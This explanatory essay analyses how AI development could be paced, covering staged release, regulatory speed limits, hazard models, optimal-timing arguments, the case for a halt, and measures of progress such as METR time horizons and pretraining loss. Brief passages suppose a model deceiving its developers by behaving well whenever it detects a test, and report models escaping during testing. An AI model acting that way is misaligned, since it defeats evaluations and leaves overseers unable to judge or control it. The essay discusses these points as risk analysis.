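A developer can also release a model to a small group before releasing it to everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a larger test is more likely to reveal a model's harms but exposes more people to them. They find that the regulator should allow immediate release if uncertainty about the harm is low. If it is high, the regulator should first limit the model to a test group, then either approve it or order its withdrawal. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a developer limiting use in order to learn.

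They prefer a limit on the number of users to a tax on harm because developers and regulators disagree about the risk, and a limit works whatever the developer believes. Under a tax, a developer who believes that a model is safe will expect to pay little for damage and will release it too widely. A regulator could correct for that by basing the tax on the developer's beliefs, but it cannot observe them, and every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

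The policy requires that the developer be able to withdraw the model after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by removing the second period, so the regulator must approve or forbid the model based on what it already knows. That probably understates the value of testing. Even if the first thousand users could never give the model up, their experience could still help a regulator decide whether to allow it for everyone else.

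More seriously, a test may itself cause the harm, as in the Hugging Face breach. Limiting the number of users does not fully limit the exposure when a model can act on its own.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits*, a company or regulator learns both from scaling up the technology and from time passing at a given scale. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), had a fixed tax and a quota that the regulator adjusts as it learns, but in that model society learned only from scaling up. In the newer model, the two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A side effect might appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and people have used it for several years, and a later discovery can change how earlier evidence should be interpreted.

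Koh and Sanguanmoo set the cap at the scale the regulator would choose, so the cap depends on how society learns. Suppose that over two years a company can scale a technology up to 10 units but cannot scale it back down. The technology is equally likely to be good, bringing society 10 a year for each unit, or bad, doing yearly harm equal to the square of its scale.

If nobody can learn anything, the best scale is 5 units in both years. If everybody will know the truth after one year regardless of scale, the regulator should cap the first year at half that, 2.5 units, then raise the cap to 10 if the technology is good and leave it at 2.5 if it is bad. But if nobody learns anything from waiting alone, and the chance of learning the truth rises steadily from zero at no scale to certainty at 10 units, the best first-year cap is 5 again. The benefit of the extra information from a larger scale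 then exactly offsets the extra danger of being unable to shrink it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem gives the worst-case guarantee for this cap. Their proof starts with a company that knows no more than the regulator. With such a company, no rule can do better than the regulator would by choosing the scale directly, so no rule can guarantee more than that. They then show that the cap always achieves at least this much, because society also gains when a better-informed company chooses to stay below the cap.

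A regulator may adopt the rule that looks best today and then relax it once the technology has grown. A company that expects this may speed up or slow down to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem shows that, for technologies with a finite number of possible scales, the moving cap is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it, even after a company has broken it. Other rules, such as a cap with added payments that encourage the company to grow toward it, can offer the same guarantee. But the regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because without them the company is more willing to stop when it learns something bad.

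This is useful for AI, where few people would trust a government's promise to keep a rule for ten years. However, it removes the temptation to change the rule only if the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government with different goals could still abolish the cap.

The theorems require the regulator to know a lot about the technology, though very little about the company. The regulator has to know how much good or harm each scale would do, how likely each case is and how its own evidence may develop. It also has to observe the scale and enforce the cap completely. In the example, a regulator that believed the harm was half its true size would set the first-year cap at 5 units instead of 2.5, and a careless company would use all of it. The guarantee holds whatever the company knows or wants, but unlike robust control, it does not cover the worst the technology might do.

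The model also includes only one company, which is always biased toward more risk, and no rival country, so the theorems do not show how much a cap would achieve if a competitor took over the work.

### A danger threshold that nobody can see

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the only evidence of danger is the disaster itself. Developers who advance in small steps hope to see signs of danger earlier, while they can still stop.

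Suppose that AI capability is at 0 and that a catastrophe will happen if it passes a hidden threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. If developers advance by 4 units in one leap, they have a 40 percent chance of passing the threshold. If they take four steps of one unit and nothing warns them, the chance is also 40 percent, because they cover the same range.

Now suppose that whenever the developers pause and look, they have an even chance of seeing a warning if the threshold is within the next unit, and that they stop for good if they see one. Developers who make a single leap can look only once, from zero. The threshold is within the first unit 10 percent of the time, and they notice it in half of those cases, so the risk falls to 35 percent. Developers who take four steps look before each one. They have an even chance of noticing the threshold in time wherever it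 lies along their path, so the risk falls to 20 percent.

The advantage shrinks if the warnings are worse or if developers do not act on them.

| Warnings | Risk with one leap | Risk with four steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Half the time, within one unit | 35% | 20% |
| Half the time, within half a unit | 37.5% | 30% |
| Half the time, within one unit, but developers ignore half of them | 37.5% | 30% |

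Smaller steps reduce the risk further only if a second look can reveal a warning that the first missed. Developers who advance by half a unit at a time usually get two looks at the threshold before they reach it. If each look is an independent chance to see a warning, the risk falls to about 11 percent. But if half of all dangers always give a warning and the other half never do, the second look doesn't help, and the risk stays at 20 percent.

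This calculation does not depend on time. Four steps in a month are as safe as four steps in ten years, provided that developers examine the results of each step and understand them before taking the next. Slowing down helps if this examination takes time, for example because researchers need months to find out why a model misbehaved. It would help very little if developers spent the extra months preparing a larger step.

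### Whether AI gives warnings

There is some evidence that it does. The Hugging Face breach was a visible failure far short of catastrophe, and Amodei, in arguing for a slowdown, assumes that researchers can learn from such misbehavior. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that continued scaling has taught people a lot, and that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now seems premature because more powerful models have not done significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

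However, nobody knows how far such incidents are from a dangerous threshold. A warning that comes much too early is hard to tell from a false alarm, and false alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning. This is why LeCun's reminder that Amodei once considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release is effective.

Warnings could also become less reliable as they become more important. A model capable of deceiving its developers might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Suppose the chance of seeing a warning is a half before the first step, a third before the second, a sixth before the third and zero before the last. The risk from four steps is then 30 percent instead of 20.

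Recursive self-improvement could raise capability by several steps between one evaluation and the next, so developers would make a large jump they hadn't planned. This risk is a better argument for a speed limit than a general appeal to caution. The limit would have to restrict how much capability can grow between evaluations and give researchers enough time to finish each one.

The more often an examination would detect a real danger, the more reassuring a clean result is. In the example, developers who find nothing can lower their estimate of the chance that the threshold lies in the next unit from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If a real danger produced a warning only one time in ten, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 9 percent. Developers can estimate the detection rate by training some models to hide a dangerous behavior and recording how often evaluators find it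 without being told about it.

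## When a slower pace lowers the risk of catastrophe, and when only a halt does

More time between steps gives developers a better chance of noticing a warning, but it also gives the models already in use more time to cause a catastrophe. Whether a slower pace makes people safer depends on which effect is larger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources of danger. State hazard accrues for each month spent at a given level of capability, because a model in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time. Step hazard accrues for each unit of capability gained, however quickly, because nobody knows a stronger model's properties before it exists. Both contribute to the hazard rate, which is the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

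The total hazard along a path of development is

H = Σ (h × t + s)

where, for each level of capability, h is the monthly state hazard, t is the number of months spent there and s is the step hazard of reaching it. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the path is 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small. Slowing down raises t and leaves s unchanged.

Suppose 12 units of capability separate today's models from reliably safe ones, and developers gain one unit a month at full speed. Each unit carries a step hazard of 0.01. State hazard is 0.001 a month at today's level but averages 0.005 along the way, because stronger models are more dangerous.

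| Plan | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 0.060 | 0.12 | 16.5% |
| Half speed | 24 | 0.120 | 0.12 | 21.3% |
| One-year pause now, then full speed | 24 | 0.072 | 0.12 | 17.5% |

Half speed adds a year of state hazard and removes no step hazard, so on its own it makes a catastrophe more likely. It is safer than full speed only if people use the extra time to lower the hazards by more than a quarter. A pause adds the year while models are still at today's weaker level, so to be safer than full speed it has to lower the later hazards by only about 7 percent. But research done during the pause would have to apply to models that researchers had never seen, whereas at half speed they could study each new model as it arrived. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan builds a model of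 pacing around that unknown.

If developers stopped for good at today's level, they would accumulate as much hazard in 15 years as they would in one year at full speed.

### A test for an intermediate pace

So far a unit of capability has been equally dangerous however fast it came. If that is true, and extra time buys no protection, no intermediate speed is ever best. Let v be the number of units gained in a year, b the benefit of each unit and D the cost of a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe that year is cv, the expected net benefit is

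bv − cvD = (b − cD)v

and every unit is worth the same amount, b − cD. If that amount is positive, developers should go as fast as they can. If it is negative, they should stop. Half speed brings half the gain or half the loss.

Now suppose that the chance is cv², so that doubling the speed quadruples the risk. The expected net benefit is bv − cv²D, and it is highest at

v = b / (2cD).

If b is 1, D is 100 and c is 0.001, the best speed is 5 units a year, with a 2.5 percent risk. At 12 units a year the risk would be 14.4 percent, and the expected harm would exceed the benefit.

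Real development probably involves both kinds of risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is c₁v + c₂v², the best speed is

v = (b − c₁D) / (2c₂D)

or zero if c₁D is larger than b. The term c₁ is the danger that each unit brings even when developers take it slowly. When that danger alone outweighs the benefit, only a halt will do. When it does not, a slower pace is best if haste adds enough danger of its own.

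There are good reasons to think haste adds some risk to each model. Evaluators may fall behind, and governments and companies need time to repair software that new models can attack. But a developer that puts every model through the same checks may run about the same risk per model whether it builds one a month or one a year. No one has measured how the pace of AI development affects the risk per model, although much of the case for a slower pace depends on it.

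Ignorance of c does not itself favor caution. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, the average is still 0.001 and the best speed is still 5 units a year. Brainard's policymaker holds back because squaring the miss also squares the unknown effect. Here the unknown number enters only once, so a planner who is neutral about risk and will learn nothing more needs only its average. (If a catastrophe would also be worse in the worlds where it is more likely, the planner needs the average of c times D.)

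When the hazard is large, uncertainty about its size can even lower the average chance of catastrophe. A known total hazard of 0.7 means a 50 percent chance. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.4, the average chance is only 38 percent, because doubling the hazard from 0.7 to 1.4 raises the chance only from 50 to 75 percent.

A planner who could learn whether c is 0 or 0.002 before choosing a pace would go at the full 12 units if c is 0 and at 2.5 if it is 0.002. This would raise the expected net benefit from 2.5 to about 6.6.

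### How much risk the benefits could justify

Development may also have a natural stopping point if its benefits shrink as people get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out where that point might be. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent, compared with the 2 percent growth that Americans are used to, and carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Society should continue as long as

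value of a year of life / a year's consumption ≤ g/δ

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. It rises with wealth, because people who already have plenty gain less from more consumption and have more to lose by dying.

If δ is 1 percent, the right side is 10, and society should use AI until the left side has climbed from 6 to 10. If relative risk aversion is 1, society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, it stops after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, the right side is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once at either level of risk aversion.

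Jones calls the figures of 1 and 2 percent for δ "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the results depend on the value chosen. In the same model, with relative risk aversion of 1, being unsure which figure is right does not justify more caution. A planner who thinks both equally likely should use AI for about 7.5 years, slightly longer than the 6.7 years that would be right if δ were known to be 1.5 percent.

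The model gives no reason for a slower pace either. In it, risk is proportional to how much society uses AI, so the decision is how much AI to use. Reaching the same level of use more slowly would be no safer.

In a second model, society faces a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth to 10 percent a year. Jones also considers an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite, and cases in which AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

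| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When relative risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. The value of extra years of life has no such limit, so someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure aging.

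Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives.

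That last figure, which many people will find hard to accept, comes partly from treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

He also leaves out safety research. He suggests that if the risk can still fall, it may be best to wait until it can fall no further before deciding whether to accept it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. The original results contained a coding error, and a correction in August 2025 found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

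### When faster growth is safer

A pause looks better in such models if they assume that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. In its first model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. A permanent halt at any level with some hazard eventually makes a catastrophe certain. Faster growth lowers the risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level, but if technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

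Economic growth may eventually make the world safer, because as people get richer they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The annual risk of catastrophe may then rise for a while before falling, as some kinds of pollution have done. In a simulation that starts with today's risk at 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

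These results are about state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider danger that comes from developing new technology, and assume that the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Developers spend less time on each advance when they move faster, so the hazard per advance is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. This is the curvature test applied to survival alone. Faster growth lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is exactly 1, as in Jones's models, and raises total risk if ζ is above 1.

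A society that already sacrifices some consumption for safety, and chooses the amount optimally, will sacrifice more when growth speeds up. This can make faster growth safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But the result relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than measures such as protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately.

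A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, this rate is finite if risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists.

The 12-unit example shows how the two hazards pull against each other. Let the monthly step hazard rise with the square of speed, with v = 1 as full speed. The average hazard per unit of capability is then

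0.005/v + 0.01v

which is lowest at v = √(0.005/0.01), or 71 percent of full speed. The total hazard there is 0.17, compared with 0.18 at full speed. At half speed it is back to 0.18. Even when haste is dangerous, slowing down without gaining any protection achieves little in this case.

2PM goes further, arguing that risk "is outrun" and that slowing progress usually makes a catastrophe more likely. This argument is a poor guide to a temporary halt, because catastrophe under stagnation becomes nearly certain only over many centuries. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a 50-year halt adds about 5 percentage points of risk, which would be worth accepting if the halt cut a 20 percent risk from AI in half.

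The theory also concerns speeding up all technology, including the technology that protects people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up but progress on safeguards depends only on how much time passes. A modest acceleration can then turn a real chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Frontier AI resembles this example if models improve faster than safety research and laws do. *Existential Risk and Growth* also assumes that governments handle the risk well, or eventually will, and supports strict regulation of how people use dangerous technology.

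A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that risk may be low today and very high at its peak. Rushing toward that peak would then be a poor way to stay safe. If putting more resources into safety can lower the peak, people have a reason to do so before they reach it.

### How long people alive today should wait

A successful superintelligence might prevent most of the deaths that people alive today would otherwise face. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never,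 launching now would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent.

That threshold says little about when to launch, because waiting may make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as

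fall in AI risk during the year > m × (1 − p)

where m is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and p is the current chance that a launch kills everyone. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
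| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is usually pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. The best delay also depends on people's preferences. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, the 8-month delay becomes 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the delay disappears.

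The short delays depend heavily on m, the annual death rate. Bostrom treats the risk of death as constant, so 40 remaining years imply that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual figure, which Carlsmith uses, is about 0.75 percent, because most people alive are not old. Using this rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the 8-month delay to about 11 years. The death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, so the correct delay is probably somewhat shorter, but still several years.

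The ethical starting point matters even more. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of other existential catastrophes and does not count ordinary deaths. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, the same kind of calculation gives a wait of 29 years when the initial AI risk is 20 percent. By then the AI risk has fallen below 1 percent. Binder was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and notes that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

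Bostrom's more detailed models let the rate of safety progress vary. He expects progress to be fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years and carries an initial risk of 20 percent. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI as soon as possible, pause for about 1.3 years, and deploy it 3.7 years before it would normally have arrived.

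Such a plan is nearly the opposite of a steady slowdown. It assumes that hurrying toward AGI adds no danger and that developers can stop when they get there. A model that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July, would make the pause much less valuable. Competition might also prevent the pause, since a company with AGI ready to sell would face more pressure to release it than one still building it. Even so, if safety researchers learn little until they have AGI to study, slowing down early uses up time that would be more valuable later.

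In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people. Another critic, discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, complains that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it loosely in favor of speed. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's ethical standpoint all things considered, but that he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and wants to know what it implies.

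Bostrom calculates that if better medicine lengthened lives without superintelligence, the best delay would be longer, in some cases by decades. He considers such advances more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, but his main results assume they don't happen.

### The case for a halt and the objections to it

The case for a halt is strongest when the next steps are very dangerous at any speed and safety research is slow. Suppose the next major step carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Postponing the step by two years lowers the risk to about 16 percent, but getting it below 5 percent takes about 13 years. Developers can hardly fill that time with small advances, so in practice they would have to stop. Lifland's case for a pause rests on similar reasoning, and he doubts that using AI to speed up safety research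 would shorten the wait to a year or two.

This conclusion can hold even when disaster is far from certain. In Jones's second model, a 10 percent risk is too high for a society with relative risk aversion of 2, unless AI also greatly lengthens lives. Even in Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch at a 50 percent risk if safety does not improve and people discount the future by 3 percent a year.

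The most direct objection to a halt is that it postpones enormous benefits. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many of them. Advocates of a halt reply that progress can continue under a ban on frontier development. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, published online by the ban's supporters at If Anyone Builds It, calls the choice between accepting AI's risks and letting civilization fade a false one, and argues that there are safer routes to an equally bright future. Companies could keep using existing models for medical research during a halt, but these might not deliver what superintelligence could. If ordinary medicine cannot defeat aging within a few decades, most people alive today will miss those benefits, and a later launch will not make up for their loss.

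A halt may also expose society to dangers other than AI. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that the rest of the world keeps changing when a technology is stopped. Opponents of nuclear power never campaigned for coal, but the economy still needed energy, so delaying nuclear plants led people to burn more coal. Similarly, a halt on frontier AI might leave people with weaker defenses against engineered diseases. Whether this outweighs the danger of continuing development depends on how much of the defense requires stronger models rather than wider use of existing ones.

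Enforcement is a harder problem, because a partial ban could drive the work underground or into military programs, and countries might sign an agreement and then cheat. An agency strong enough to prevent that might be hard to remove afterward. Supporters of a halt point out that governments control nuclear material without having created a global tyranny, and that the largest data centers are at least as easy to find as nuclear material. This argument will weaken if training dangerous models becomes cheap. A halt would then need either more intrusive monitoring or a limit on research into better algorithms.

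The last difficulty is that a laboratory could move faster once the halt ends. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. The laboratory could then repeat its old development path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would start at twice its former speed, because Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

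Whether this catch-up growth is dangerous depends on how the hazard curves as speed increases. In the 12-unit example, the monthly step hazard is again 0.01 times the square of speed.

| Plan | Months of development | Step hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed now | 12 | 0.12 |
| Steady half speed | 24 | 0.06 |
| One-year pause, then full speed | 12 | 0.12 |
| One-year pause, then double speed | 6 | 0.24 |

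If nobody learns anything useful during the pause, catching up at double speed afterward has twice the step hazard of never pausing and four times that of a steady slowdown. If the risk per unit does not depend on speed, all four plans have the same step hazard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate an indefinite ban, would also restrict computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, which would reduce the progress that could quickly follow if the ban ended. Since a ban on building data centers is hard to reverse, a government could instead let chips accumulate during a halt and limit how fast developers may use them when work resumes. It would then need some way to tell how fast capability was growing.

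## Measuring how fast AI is moving

Limiting how fast AI capability grows, whether after a halt or instead of one, requires a way to measure that growth. In late 2026, the available measures gave conflicting results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that one measure of OpenAI's progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A widely used public index of capability showed no recent speed-up as of August. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress was steady.

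Central bankers have had to set policy using indicators nearly as unreliable as these, and economists have worked out how much to trust them. Whether the economists' methods suit AI depends on what each indicator measures and how it errs.

### Four speeds

A policy could target the growth of training compute, the growth of capability, the automation of AI research, or the spread of AI through the economy. One of these can speed up while another slows down.

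Compute is the easiest input to count, but a company that finds better training methods can build a stronger model with the same amount. To measure that gain, it can estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains one model with 10 units of compute and its successor with 30. The old methods would have needed 100 units to match the successor, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But some methods work better at a larger scale, so part of that gain comes from the extra compute. If the company had used the new methods with only 10 units, the old ones would have needed 25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The smaller figure is the right one for predicting what happens if research speeds up but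 the supply of chips does not.

Automating research matters because it could make progress feed on itself, but it is only an input to progress. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic's overall progress would speed up by less than that if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

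Economic use of AI can lag far behind its test scores. METR found in March that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic checks in a standard test. Use can also grow faster while frontier development slows. Fist and Khan suggest moving people and compute from the riskiest automated research to spreading AI more widely. Someone worried about losing their job might find that harder to live with than the current situation, even though it would count as pacing.

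### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as the length of a task. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers first record how long human experts take to complete each of many tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four hours. This does not mean the model can work alone for four hours. The horizon is shorter at 80 percent reliability.

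METR originally estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, the figure Fist and Khan use. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had data on only six models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a January 2026 revision confirmed the speed-up and put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

A test stops being informative once models can complete nearly all of it, so in November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives the earlier doubling time as four months. But models were weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In the title of METR's own account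 of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Long tasks are hard to time because few people attempt them, and when nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate how long a success would have taken. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people's times usually differ, METR's time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

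Equal steps on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 26 models and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a constant rate would appear to move quickly through the first range and then slow down.

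### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can rank every model, because the weakest fail all of a hard one and the strongest pass all of an easy one. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a similar index for mathematics illustrates how to join the tests together. It assumes that

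chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

The units are therefore arbitrary. If a is 1 and b is 0, increasing a model's ability from 0 to 1 raises its chance of a correct answer from 50 to 73 percent, but increasing it from 1 to 2 raises the chance only to 88 percent. The index counts these as equal improvements. Nobody knows whether the 20 points after GPT-5 will matter as much to the world as the 20 before it. They might matter ten times as much, in which case AI's effects would grow rapidly even while the index rose steadily.

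Epoch AI's April study compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on the index, on METR's time horizons and on the mathematics index. Separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

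The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes the skills easy to train. AI progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Fist and Khan report that as of August, Epoch AI's index showed no further speed-up.

### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for measuring AI progress by pretraining loss, which requires no exam questions. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and is unrelated to the policymaker's loss in earlier sections. Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of the model's intelligence, which other methods mostly harness.

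*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate." The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 60 percent gives 0.51. The model's overall loss is the average over every word or part of a word in the test text.

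OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. They left out an even stronger model that OpenAI has not released.

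Other ways of fitting the trend put the change at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress around 2024 could look slower than it was and the later change larger.

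Even an accurate curve would not explain what changed. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then released two years of ordinary human research at once. Three years at the old rate and nine months at the new one lower the loss by about 0.18, the same as a steady fall of 0.05 a year over the whole period. If gw is right, the rapid improvement should end when the backlog does, but it could continue or grow if AI models are now doing the research.

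The more serious limitation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much recent progress is not reflected in loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at the same loss still rose over time, at 52 percent of the rate at which the best of these models improved. The share could be quite different at the leading companies.

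On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a loss curve for the company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks it is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

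### Measurements inside the companies

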